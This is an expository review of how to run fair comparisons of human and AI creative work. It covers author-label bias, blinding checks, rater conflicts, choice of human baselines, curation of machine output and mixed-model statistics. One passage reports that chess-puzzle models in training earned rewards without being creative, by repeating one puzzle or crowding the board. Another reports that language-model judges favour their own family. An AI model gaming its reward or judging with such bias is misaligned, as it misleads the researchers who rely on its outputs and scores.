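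Raters who choose between two works are affected as well. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 versions, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version in each of those 30 styles from a plain account of the incident and a one-line instruction.

In 2025 experiments, 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched a named style, such as science fiction or Cockney dialect. One group saw no information about the authors, another saw true author labels, and a third saw the labels reversed. Thirteen language models did the same task.

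| Labels | People chose the GPT-4 passage | Language models chose the GPT-4 passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

For people, the difference between true and reversed labels is 13.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.46 to 2.11). The drop from no labels to true ones accounts for 7.5 points, and the rise from no labels to reversed ones accounts for the other 6.2. The experiment cannot separate dislike of AI from admiration for human authors, because changing the labels always moved the word "human" from one passage to the other.

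The experiment also cannot fully separate human authorship from fame, because the human label named Queneau and his translator, while the other named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, and with one that described an "award-winning AI", and found a similar bias each time. But only language models judged these versions, so part of the effect on people may come from Queneau's name. The result also concerns how well a passage fits a style, which is a narrower question than how good it is.

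People who saw no authorship labels took about 116 seconds per decision, compared with about 90 for those who did. This fits the researchers' view that readers use authorship as a shortcut when the text alone leaves them unsure.

The language models' bias was 34.3 points, about two and a half times that of the human raters. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages by all 14 of them, and the bias was 25.8 points. Swapping the labels reversed a model's choice in about a third of cases, and the reasons it gave tended to change too. When a model mentioned vocabulary or the rules of the style under both sets of labels, it used that criterion to favor the other passage after the swap in roughly 30% of cases. This happened in 13% of cases for novelty and 9% for clarity. Researchers who use a language model as a judge therefore need to remove authors' names, as they would for a human panel.

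### Whether experts have the same bias

Most participants in these experiments were not experts. Sears and Weisberg, for example, recruited theirs through an online research service. The bias could well be larger or smaller among novelists or editors, but these experiments do not show which.

Experts may depend less on a label because they can get more from the text. There is a little evidence for this from one of Queneau's styles, the lipogram, which is a text that avoids a chosen letter. GPT-4 was supposed to avoid the letter *e* but used it nine times. Of the people who saw true labels, 12 of 31 chose the GPT-4 version, compared with only 6 of 33 when it was labelled as written by a person. The numbers are small, but the human label evidently did not lead more people to choose a text whose failure anyone could check. Experts may notice a badly handled point of view almost as easily as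 other people notice a forbidden letter.

Professional writers compete with language models for work, and some object to how companies trained the models, so they have more reason than ordinary readers to want the human story to win. The trained readers who preferred the fine-tuned model's prose to that of their fellow writers had not been told which passages came from the model, so their ratings do not show whether writers favor human work when they know the source.

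Researchers could easily add a direct test to an existing study by randomly labeling each work as human-made for some experts and machine-made for others, and telling them the truth afterwards. If experts were as biased as the people in Haverals and Martin's experiment, about 200 choices with true labels and 200 with reversed labels would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Twenty experts judging 20 pairs each would make that many choices, but choices by the same expert are not fully independent, so a few more experts would be safer. Three experts judging ten pairs each would make only 30 choices, which is far too few.

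Until researchers have run such tests, it is safest not to reveal the source to experts, either directly or through file names, layout or the order of the works. If the consent form has to mention AI, all the experts should see the same sentence, such as "Some of the works may be machine-made."

### Checking whether the blinding worked

Raters may guess the source even when it is hidden. In a blinding check, the researcher asks them to guess it after they have scored everything. Asking earlier would lead them to look for signs of the source while rating, which might affect the remaining scores.

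The researcher should report the guesses separately for each source. If three quarters of the works come from machines, a rater who always answers "machine" is right 75% of the time without detecting anything. It also helps to check each rater's accuracy. If eight of ten raters guess at random and two are always right, the overall accuracy is only 60%, even though the study was not blind for two of the raters.

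The guesses also give a rough idea of how much attribution bias could have changed the result:

shift in favour of humans = label effect × (share of human works believed human − share of machine works believed human)

The label effect is the difference in score between believing that a person made a work and believing that a machine did. Suppose works score 0.4 points higher when raters believe a person made them. If raters identify both sources correctly 65% of the time, they believe that 65% of the human works and 35% of the machine works are human. The label effect then raises the average score of the human works, relative to the machine works, by 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 0.12 points. That hardly matters if the machine works lead by 0.5 points, but it could explain the whole lead if the human works are ahead by 0.1.

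The shift is larger when machine works are easy to spot. In a 2015 listening test by Kathiresan, which Bauer describes, listeners judged 73% of the human melodies and 22.5% of the computer melodies to be human compositions. The same label effect of 0.4 points would have shifted the comparison in that test by about 0.20 points.

The shift can also be negative. In the Villanova experiment with 40% accuracy, readers took the ChatGPT story for the human one in 60% of the pairs, so the shift would be 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.60), or −0.08 points, in the machine's favour. With accuracy well below 50%, readers may have noticed a difference between the stories but misread it, for example by assuming that the story they liked better must be the human one.

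These figures are probably upper limits, because a rater with a vague suspicion is likely to react less strongly than one who has read a label. The formula also needs a label effect measured on similar works and raters, but for experts, researchers will often have to use one measured on lay readers.

Works that raters guess are machine-made will often score lower than the rest, but this does not prove bias, because a rater's low opinion of a work can be the reason for the guess.

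Suppose a person wrote all 100 stories being rated. Fifty are strong and score 6, and fifty are weak and score 4. Raters score each story before guessing whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the guess cannot affect the score. They assume that machines write badly, and guess "machine" for 40 of the weak stories and 10 of the strong ones. The stories guessed to be machine-made average (40 × 4 + 10 × 6) / 50 = 4.4, and the others average 5.6. The gap is 1.2 points, although the raters have no attribution bias.

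Comparing raters who read the same story does not show whether their beliefs about its source affected their scores. If one rater gave it a 3 and guessed "machine" while another gave it a 7 and guessed "human", each may have based the guess on how much they liked the story. A feature of the text can also affect both the score and the guess, since a cliché makes a story worse and more typical of a machine. Only randomly assigned labels can separate the effect of belief from these other causes, because the researcher then determines what the rater believes.

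Raters' guesses about the source are worth collecting separately from their opinions of the text. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said how far they agreed with it. They guessed correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. Asking only about agreement would not have shown how well they could identify the source.

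### The other works in the session

The works a rater has already seen influence how they score the next one, even when they try to judge it on its own. A competent story can look weak after a brilliant one and strong after a poor one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. The opposite effect, assimilation, moves a score towards those of neighbouring works. For example, a rater in a generous mood after a wonderful story might give the next one an extra point.

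In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had English teachers and paid online workers rate short stories by people and by GPT-2, a 2019 language model that often lost the thread of a story. When the workers saw one text at a time, their ratings did not distinguish the model's stories from the human ones, though the teachers' ratings did. When the workers saw a human text beside the machine's, they rated the machine text lower, and their ratings did distinguish the two.

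The researchers considered the second set of ratings better because the human text gave the workers a reference point. That is convincing for GPT-2, because its faults were real and the teachers had noticed them without help. But side-by-side ratings are not necessarily more accurate, since comparing two good texts may exaggerate a small difference. A researcher who wants to know which source writes better stories can show them together, while one who wants to know how a reader will like a machine story found on its own should show it alone.

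Contrast may also have widened the gap in the 2023 study with *New Yorker* stories, because experts read every machine story close to a professional version of the same story. The gap was far too large for contrast to explain all of it, but experts who had read only machine stories might well have passed them on more of the tests.

The order in which experts judge works can also affect their ratings. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert Opinion and Compensation*, studied the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels, where finalists draw lots for playing order. Early players tended to receive lower rankings from the jury than late ones, though the random order means the late players were presumably no better on average. Judges may hold back high marks at first in case someone better comes along.

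Tiredness has a less predictable effect. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people and found that accuracy at identifying the source fell after about 30 articles. The evidence is thin because participants averaged only about two judgments each, so very few can have reached 30. The study also measured how well people identified the source, not how they rated quality. Still, a study that asks experts to score several hundred works should check whether their standards stay consistent throughout.

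When the panel is small, chance can put most of the machine works early in the session, even if each rater gets a separate random order. It is therefore better to arrange the orders so that each source appears equally often in each part of the session. With either method, the set as a whole still influences the ratings.

Raters can also practise on a few works that cover the full range of quality, so that they are not still working out what deserves a top score when they score the first stories. The practice works will also influence the scores, as the example solutions did in Laverghetta and colleagues' experiment, so every rater should see the same ones. To detect drift, the researcher can put the same few works near the start for half the panel and near the end for the other half. If those works average 6.0 at the start and 5.4 at the end, raters became about 0.6 points harsher, and the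 researcher can allow for that.

### Raters with a stake in the result

The people most willing to spend days scoring works often already know the project. They may have advised its developers, tested early versions or written some of the human works. For example, the experts who judged one set of machine-made chess puzzles had been in contact with the project before.

Raters who helped to build the system can be expected to favour the machine, and those who wrote for the human baseline to favour people, even if they don't intend to. They may also recognise some of the works, including outputs they saw during development, in which case their rating is not blind even if nobody tells them the source.

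A problem also arises when developers adjust a system to match what experts tell them is creative, and the same experts then rate its output. High scores show that the system was fitted to those experts' tastes, which other experts may not share. The result will be too favourable to the machine even if the raters are honest and cannot tell which works it made.

Language models can have a similar conflict of interest as judges. Haverals and Martin list favouritism towards models of the same family among the biases that earlier researchers had documented. A model should therefore not be the only judge of a contest that includes it or another model from its family.

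Ideally, raters should have had no part in the project. If the field is too small for that, nobody should score their own work, a rule that Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon applied to their 28 writers. Raters may still favor their own group, so researchers should also state each rater's connection to the project and report the scores of connected and independent raters separately.

Suppose three independent experts rate the machine's works 0.2 points higher on average than the human works, and two experts who advised the developers rate them 1.0 point higher. The average lead across all five is (3 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.0) / 5 = 0.52 points. With so few raters, the two advisers might just have different tastes from the other three. But a reader who sees only the 0.52 cannot know that most of the machine's lead came from the advisers.

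## Choosing the human and machine works to compare

People's creative work varies widely in quality, so what "human level" means depends on which human works a researcher chooses for the comparison. Two studies of film synopses show how much this choice matters. In one, which *The Reader is the Metric* includes among its collections, 68 business students rated 61 synopses by average writers and 61 by a small language model trained for the task. The model's synopses scored higher than the human ones for attractiveness and almost as high for creativity. *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) instead compared GPT-4 with the award-winning novelist Patricio Pron. Six literary critics and scholars gave Pron's synopses an average of 1.94 out of 3 for creativity, about twice GPT-4's average.

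GPT-4 was far more capable than the small model, but only GPT-4 lost badly. Its opponent was much better, and its raters were probably harder to please. A list of six comparisons in *The Reader is the Metric* has the same problem. In the two that machines clearly lost, literary experts rated them against professional writers. In the two that machines won, lay readers did the rating. The list has no case of experts rating average writers, so we can't use it to separate the effect of better opponents from that of more demanding raters. Opponents alone don't explain the results, because in Porter and Machery's study, one of the two that machines won, lay readers often preferred machine-written poems even to those of canonical authors such as Shakespeare.

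### Which question each baseline answers

The cheapest human baseline comes from people recruited online. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), 644 people each wrote four metaphors for £3.50, taking a median of 20 minutes. Comparing a machine's work with theirs shows whether it does better than ordinary adults who have no special reason to try hard. Researchers still need to define "ordinary adults", since about half of these writers were by design not native English speakers, and leaving them out could change the human average.

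*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) uses human stories by hobbyists, who chose to write. The stories come from a collection of 303,358 that Reddit users wrote in response to one another's prompts. The researchers picked three prompts that had drawn many replies. They kept duplicates and near-duplicates because they wanted to know how often people come up with the same idea. Someone comparing average quality might reasonably remove these.

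Comparing a machine with students tests whether it outdoes people who are still learning a craft, but students vary widely in skill. Kaufman and colleagues used undergraduates who wrote haiku-like poems in ten minutes. Most of the 28 writers in the study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon were also students, several of whom have since won major fellowships or signed contracts with large publishers. A machine may therefore outdo Kaufman's undergraduates and still be well behind Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writers.

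Working professionals are the right baseline for testing whether a machine could do work that people are now paid to do. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) uses every short story in *The New Yorker* from 2010 to 2019, though it measures how predictable the stories are rather than how good. Using every story from a period prevents researchers from picking the ones that suit them, although the magazine's editors had already chosen these from a larger number. The study also uses stories that skilled writers produced in workshops, which are probably closer to what such writers produce when given a task.

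Celebrated works set the highest standard. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for judging literary quality, has 50 stories by writers such as Chekhov, Kafka and Woolf. People have kept reading these stories for generations, and they are usually among their writers' best. Comparing machine stories with them shows whether a machine can match the best work in the field, but a machine could fall short of Kafka and still write better than nearly everyone alive. The set also contains 30 competent but often formulaic stories from commercial magazines such as *Weird Tales*, which help by providing a lower standard for comparison.

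A single famous person can also represent the top of a field. Marco and colleagues took the chess match between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov as a precedent. Recruiting only one writer, the novelist Pron, allowed them to use 60 assignments and a detailed set of questions for the critics. However, the result is specific to Pron, and critics who dislike his style might have scored another novelist quite differently.

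Researchers with the resources should include at least two human baselines, one weaker and one stronger than they expect the machine to be. The result places the machine between two known groups, which is more informative than showing only whether it scored above or below one.

### Giving people and machines the same task

Marco and colleagues criticise the 2023 comparison with *New Yorker* stories because the professionals had to invent their plots and the models did not. In their own study, Pron and GPT-4 each proposed 30 film titles, then each wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for every one of the 60 titles.

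This design also shows that the source of a shared prompt can affect scores. When the title was Pron's rather than its own, GPT-4's synopses scored 57% higher for originality of style, from a low base, and 45% higher for how well they would suit an anthology. Pron did no worse with GPT-4's titles and scored 9% higher for creativity, having disliked them so much that he "tried to take them in completely different directions". When a model works from a human premise, its score therefore includes some help from a person. Taking half the prompts from each side, as this study did, lets researchers measure this effect.

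Raters may reward length, so most careful studies control it. The writers and models in the study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon had to produce 200 to 450 words, and every story in *SAGE* has between 2,000 and 8,000. In a range that wide, one source's stories could cluster near 2,000 words and another's near 8,000, so researchers should report each source's average length as well as the limits. A short limit also restricts what a study can test, because a 450-word passage can show whether a model writes good sentences but not whether it can sustain a plot.

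Giving both equal time makes less sense, because a model can write in seconds what takes a person an afternoon. Researchers can more usefully match the opportunities that time provides, such as the number of drafts, the chance to revise and access to reference material, and should report any differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, has a checklist that would suit creative work well. Developers who use a human baseline must state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's.

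A newer problem is that the human writers may use a language model. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite estimates that by late 2024, language models had helped to write 10% to 24% of the text in areas such as consumer complaints, job listings and corporate communications. Those figures don't cover paid creative tasks, but someone earning £3.50 for four metaphors has a reason to save time by using a model.

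Undisclosed use of models by human writers makes the two sources look more alike than they are. Suppose stories people wrote without a model average 6 and the machine's average 5. If one in five of the "human" stories came from a similar model, the human average falls to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8, and the gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.8. A machine's lead would shrink in the same proportion. A researcher can't correct for this without knowing how common undisclosed use was. Partial use is even harder to correct for, because a person who edits with a model may produce something better than either would alone.

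Researchers can avoid this problem by watching people write or by using works from before chatbots existed, such as the *New Yorker* stories of 2010 to 2019. But older published works may be in a model's training data, and the model may repeat parts of them. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* left out public writing forums partly to reduce this risk. That may help, but a decade-old story in a famous magazine could well be in the training data too. New work written under supervision avoids both problems but costs much more.

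### Selecting the machine's works

A model can write more stories than experts can read, so someone has to choose which ones the experts rate. Curated output consists of works that people or a program picked from a larger set. Its scores depend on both the model and how the works were selected.

The effect of picking can be very large. If a model's scores follow a bell curve and a picker chooses the most promising work from each batch, the expected gain is:

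gain = correlation between the picker's scores and the raters' × expected top score in the batch (in standard deviations above the mean) × standard deviation of the works

The best of 10 works is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. Selection can therefore raise a model's scores without any change to the model. Suppose a model's stories average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. If someone who agrees perfectly with the raters picks one story in every 50, the picked stories will average about 7.25. If the picker's scores correlate with the raters' scores at only 0.5, the picked stories will still average about 6.1.

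People who select works for a comparison disagree with the raters partly because raters disagree with one another. In the contest with Pron, GPT-4's synopses received the top score for creativity 11 times, but never from two critics for the same text. Someone who selected a synopsis because one critic loved it might have been disappointed by the next critic's score.

Published human work is selected too. A magazine that prints one in 50 of the stories it receives selects as heavily as a researcher who picks one output in 50. Comparing a model's first attempt with a published story therefore favours the human, while comparing its best output with whatever a volunteer wrote in five minutes favours the machine. To avoid these biases, a researcher can compare unselected works from both sources, or have the same people pick the same share from each. If neither is possible, reporting the machine's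 scores with and without selection at least shows how much selection affected them.

*SAGE* took its 20 machine stories from a public collection with human ratings. It used ten stories with high ratings, five with average ones and five with low ones, to see whether its framework could tell them apart. That is a sensible way to test a measure, but the average score of these 20 stories doesn't represent what the models usually write.

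### Chess puzzles from books, games and a model

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025), whether the human or machine puzzles score higher depends on which puzzles are compared. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a model on about 4.4 million puzzles that a program had extracted from games people played on the chess website Lichess. They then trained the model further by rewarding it for positions that passed two tests. A chess engine (a program that analyses positions) had to find one move that was clearly better than any other, and that move had to be counter-intuitive, which the researchers measured mainly by how deeply the engine had to search before finding it.

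The researchers tuned the second test on small sets of good and bad examples from Lichess, the model's own early output and three books on creative chess. After the extra training, 2.5% of the model's positions passed both tests, up from 0.22%, compared with 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles.

Eight players with Lichess ratings of 2000 to 2400 then rated 40 puzzles in random order: ten from the three books, ten from Lichess, ten machine puzzles that a program had selected, and ten machine puzzles from a booklet that people had helped to put together. The players scored five qualities from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect). The table gives the averages.

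| Source of puzzles | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 | 2.60 |
| Online games (Lichess) | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 | 2.41 |
| Machine, selected automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 | 2.59 |
| Machine, picked with human help | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 | 2.39 |

Whether the machine or human puzzles score higher for creativity depends on which sets are compared. The automatically selected machine puzzles scored 0.40 points higher than the puzzles from online games but 0.29 lower than the book puzzles. The machine puzzles picked with human help scored 0.09 higher than the book puzzles. Someone could accurately report any of these differences as the result of comparing machine and human work.

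The puzzles picked with human help scored above the books on creativity, fun and counter-intuitiveness, but below them on realism and difficulty. The automatically selected puzzles scored below the books on all five qualities. The paper's summary describes the machine's puzzles as more creative than those in the books, which is true of the booklet but not of the automatically selected puzzles.

The puzzles from online games are also an odd human baseline, because people played the moves but nobody composed the puzzles. Beating them shows that the model improved on its training material, which is an achievement, but it gives little evidence of how the model compares with human composers.

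*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made the booklet. They generated about 4 million positions with several models, ranked them by the training reward, and sorted them by theme, such as a sacrifice or an unexpected retreat. People then looked through the top 50 for each theme, with help from players officially rated 2200 to 2300.

The booklet puzzles scored 0.38 higher for creativity than the automatically selected ones, which in turn outscored the online games by slightly more. Human selection probably accounts for much of the booklet's lead, but the booklet also drew on more kinds of model. Automatic selection was weak here because the program ranked puzzles by the same measure that the model had learned to satisfy, whereas a person can reject a dull puzzle that satisfies it. Feng and colleagues found that models in training learned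 to earn rewards without being creative, for example by producing one successful puzzle repeatedly or by crowding the board with extra pieces. Safeguards reduced these behaviours but did not end them.

### How the project's own measure and contacts shaped the test

Every puzzle, including those from the books, first had to pass the project's two tests. The researchers gave each source the same mix of seven themes and then took the puzzles that ranked highest for counter-intuitiveness. Matching the themes was a good idea, since otherwise one source might have scored higher just by having more queen sacrifices.

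The filter is harder to defend because it restricted the human baseline to puzzles that did well on a measure built to train the machine. Some book examples failed because the engine found a second solution or because the program did not recognise their theme. The filter may have raised the books' ratings by removing flawed puzzles, or lowered them by removing beautiful ones that an engine solves quickly. If the raters had also scored ten book puzzles chosen by an independent chess editor, the results would have shown which. The ten Lichess puzzles were also far from typical, since about 98% of that site's puzzles would have failed the filter.

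The examples used to tune the measure also came partly from the same three books as the human puzzles. The model had therefore learned to imitate one idea of creativity, which those books helped to define, and the study then chose works that fitted that idea, though this doesn't make the ratings wrong.

At least some of the eight raters also seem to have influenced the project before the final study. The acknowledgements thank 11 people for evaluating puzzles in "various rating tasks", particularly the human study, and describe their feedback as instrumental in directing the work. They don't specify who did which task, so some of the eight may have seen nothing before the final study. But the system's lead over the books was only 0.09 points, so even a slight preference for it among raters who had helped to steer it could have decided the order.

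### What three outside reviewers thought of the booklet

The team also sent the booklet to three well-known chess authors. Amatzia Avni is an International Master for chess compositions, and Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler are grandmasters. They chose their favourite puzzles and explained what they liked about them.

Two of the three reviewers, Avni and Levitt, had each written or co-written one of the books from which the human puzzles came. The project had also taken many of its themes from those books, and the booklet credited some of them by name and printed a book example beside the machine's puzzles. Avni and Levitt were therefore judging a system that had been partly fitted to the taste shown in their own books. All three reviewers knew that the puzzles were machine-made, and none of them scored human puzzles for comparison. Their comments are useful as criticism, but they can't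 show whether the machine's puzzles are better than people's.

All three praised the booklet. Avni considered it a useful addition to chess literature for training and enjoyment. Levitt called the positions a pioneering step in the partnership between people and AI, but judged the endgame compositions "not yet at a prize-winning level". Sadler dislikes puzzles in which one side's pieces are obviously misplaced, but he enjoyed many of the positions and singled out one that combined two familiar ideas in a way he did not remember seeing.

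Feng and colleagues describe the reviews as "exceptionally positive", but the fuller account by Veeriah and colleagues is more mixed. The reviewers found some positions trivial and some unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. They wanted more complex variations, stronger defences for the losing side and more surprising combinations of themes. They had these serious reservations even though people had already picked the puzzles from the best of 4 million positions.

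The reviewers also seldom chose the same puzzles. Of the nine that the review discusses, only one appealed to all three. In it, White sacrifices both rooks so that a badly placed queen can travel the length of the board and begin an unstoppable attack. Avni liked that the queen's long move attacks and defends at once, Levitt liked the paradox of the sacrifice, and Sadler liked the geometry, which he thought people would struggle to see. The review lists each of the other eight as one reviewer's choice, with three for Avni, two for Levitt and three for Sadler. Levitt and Sadler named only some of their favourites, so the overlap may be larger, but Veeriah and colleagues confirm that the three rarely agreed.

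Because the booklet was curated, a different picker could have given the machine a higher or lower score against the books, even with the same model. If Sadler alone had picked the booklet, it would probably have contained fewer unnatural positions, and Levitt might have insisted on deeper ones.

### Artists, non-artists and an image model

Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, used two human baselines and two kinds of machine image. The 27 visual artists had to show an art degree, proof of enrolment or a professional portfolio. The 26 non-artists came from 13 countries and various fields, but according to the preprint, *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap*, the researchers recruited them through their own faculty. The non-artists' average age was 25, so they are more representative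 of young people in contact with a university than of the general public.

Participants looked at 12 abstract shapes for 45 seconds each and imagined pictures that could start from them. They listed their ideas, chose one for each shape and drew it on paper in no more than two minutes. The researchers did not mention creativity. Because participants drew on paper in a laboratory, they could not get help from a model.

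The machine images came from Stable Diffusion XL, an image model from 2023. The researchers trained it further on the participants' drawings so that its pictures would look similar, and gave it the same abstract shapes. For the "human-inspired" images, they put a participant's idea in the prompt, such as "whale" or "camping tent". For the "self-guided" images, they used the same prompt without an idea. They removed pictures that contained colour or writing, which left 1,000 images: 283 by artists, 265 by non-artists, 230 human-inspired and 222 self-guided.

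The raters were 255 people recruited online, who did not know where the images came from. Each person rated 120 images, drawn equally from the four groups, and every image received at least 30 ratings. Raters scored each image from 1 to 7 on liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity, and the researchers combined these scores into one creativity score. The averages were fairly reliable, with coefficients of 0.77 to 0.86 for the five qualities.

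The artists' drawings scored highest. In the researchers' statistical model of the combined score, the non-artists' drawings were 0.35 below the artists' drawings, the human-inspired images 0.43 below and the self-guided images 0.83 below.

As with the chess puzzles, the result depends on which human and machine works are compared. The human-inspired images scored close to the non-artists' drawings, and the difference of 0.07 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Rondini and colleagues conclude that the model performed on a par with non-experts when it had a human idea. That is a little generous, because the non-artists scored significantly higher on three of the five qualities, including originality. The model scored clearly lower than the artists, and without a human idea it also scored clearly lower than the non-artists.

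Adding a participant's idea to the prompt raised the machine's score by about 0.40, slightly more than the gap between non-artists and artists. The researchers take this as evidence that image models need human guidance to be creative. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that this model did much better when the subject came from outside the model. No condition tested ideas from a language model, so the experiment can't show whether the idea had to come from a person.

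The order of the groups also depended on who did the rating. When GPT-4o rated the same images, its overall scores did not differ significantly between human and machine work, and they correlated only weakly with the human raters' scores. When the researchers showed it four example images with human ratings before each judgment, it ranked the groups in the same order as the human raters had.

Rondini and colleagues left out newer models that handle both text and images because they could not train those closed systems to draw in the participants' style. Their result therefore applies to one older model that generates images from prompts. A newer system could generate an idea for a subject before drawing, and the self-guided images fell furthest behind at that step.

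## Testing a difference between average scores

A gap between two sources' average scores may reflect a real difference, or it may come from the particular works and raters in the study. To judge which is more likely, a researcher has to estimate how much the gap would change if someone repeated the study with other works and raters.

### The parts of a score

Each score is a sum of several parts:

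score = source average + work − severity + leaning + error

The source average is the score a typical work from that source gets from a typical rater. The work part is how far a particular work lies above or below that average. Leaning is a rater's liking or dislike for one source, apart from their general severity. Error is the rest of the score, and it includes the rater's taste for the particular work if each rater scores each work only once.

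Suppose a source's stories average 5.0, and one of them is 0.6 points better than average. Its rater generally scores 0.8 points lower than the average rater but favors this source by 0.2 points. The rater is also having a bad day, which lowers the score by 0.3. The story gets 5.0 + 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 4.7. A researcher can't separate these parts using a single score, but can estimate how much each part varies when several raters score several works.

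Differences in rater severity cancel out if every rater scores the same mix of machine and human works. Otherwise they can produce a gap between sources that are equally good. Suppose ten machine works and ten human works all deserve a 5, but one rater scores a point too low and another a point too high. If the harsh rater scores eight of the machine works and two of the human works, and the generous rater scores the rest, the machine works average 4.4 and the human works 5.6.

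A rater who dislikes machine prose lowers only the machine's average, and having them read more works does not remove this bias. Adding raters helps if some favor machines and others favor humans, but if they all favor the same source, the scores look exactly as they would if that source were better.

### Why 80 ratings are not 80 independent results

The standard error of a difference is how much the difference would typically vary between repetitions of the study. A difference is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

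Take a study with 10 works from each of two sources and 8 raters who score all 20. Let the variance be 0.25 for works within a source, 0.04 for each rater's leaning on each source and 0.30 for error. Severity has cancelled out, so the formula leaves it out:

standard error = √[2 × (works variance / works + leaning variance / raters + error variance / ratings)]

The numbers of works and ratings are per source, and the formula multiplies by 2 because both averages vary. The result is √[2 × (0.25/10 + 0.04/8 + 0.30/80)] = √[2 × (0.025 + 0.005 + 0.00375)] = √0.0675, or about 0.26. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent formula and versions for many other designs.

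A researcher who treats the 80 ratings per source as independent would add up the variances (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.59) and divide by 80. The standard error would be √(2 × 0.59/80), or about 0.12. This is too small because a story's quality affects all eight of its ratings.

With the wrong standard error, a gap of 0.4 points looks like more than three standard errors, when the correct figure is about one and a half. If the two sources were equally good, a test using the wrong standard error would report a significant difference about 36% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

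The researcher can average the ratings before testing, but what they average over determines how far the conclusion extends.

| What the test treats as independent | Standard error | What the conclusion covers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ratings per source | 0.12 | Not valid |
| 8 raters, each with one difference between sources | 0.13 | Other raters, but only these works |
| 10 works per source, each with one average | 0.24 | Other works, but only these raters |
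| Both works and raters | 0.26 | Other works and other raters |

Some of the results in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) depended on this choice of unit. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the American standards institute NIST, draws a similar distinction for AI benchmarks, between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. A claim that a model writes better stories than students is of the second kind, because it covers more than the ten stories in the study.

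The chess-puzzle study also had ten works per source and eight raters. If its variances were similar to these, the booklet's 0.09-point lead over the books was about a third of a standard error.

More raters cannot make up for too few works. Using 80 raters instead of 8 lowers the standard error only from 0.26 to 0.23, and even an unlimited number would leave it at √(2 × 0.25/10), or 0.22. Doubling the works to 20 per source while keeping 8 raters lowers it to 0.20.

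### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates all the parts of a score together. It treats the difference between sources as a fixed effect, a single quantity to estimate, and the raters and works as random effects, meaning samples from larger populations. In the statistical language R, the model for this design is:

score ~ source + (source | rater) + (1 | work)

The second term gives every rater a severity and a leaning, and the third gives every work its own quality. When every rater has scored every work, the result is close to that of the formula above. The model is more useful when some ratings are missing or when the researcher wants to allow for another factor, such as length. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a comparison of advice about diabetes, repeated its analysis with word count added.

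That study's model allowed for differences in raters' severity but not in their leaning. In the example, leaving out leaning would give a standard error of 0.24 instead of 0.26 with ten works per source. With 100 works per source, it would give 0.08 instead of 0.13, because most of the remaining uncertainty would then come from leaning. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), which compared film synopses by people and by a small model, let the difference between sources vary by rater and by title.

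A mixed model needs enough raters to estimate how much their leanings vary. With three or four, the software may estimate this variance as zero or fail to fit the model. A zero estimate from so few raters is poor evidence that raters do not differ in their leanings. Judd and colleagues generally favour including every random effect that the design allows, and dropping some only if the software cannot fit the model.

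Scores for works by the same person are not independent. If two novelists write five stories each, the study has ten human stories but only two human writers. A model with a random effect for the writer would show how uncertain any conclusion about novelists in general is.

### Adjusting for severity

The simplest adjustment is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 from one rater and 4, 6 and 8 from another both become −1, 0 and 1. This removes differences in severity and in how much of the scale each rater uses, but it does not remove a rater's leaning. The original units are also lost, so nobody can tell from the standardised scores whether the works were good or bad.

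Standardising can also remove part of the real difference when raters score different mixes of human and machine works. Suppose human works deserve a 6 and machine works a 4, and two equally severe raters score ten works each. One scores eight human works and two machine works, with a mean of 5.6, and the other scores two human works and eight machine works, with a mean of 4.4. After subtracting each rater's mean, the human works average 0.64 and the machine works −0.64, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.28. If one rater had scored only human works and the other only machine works, the gap would have been zero.

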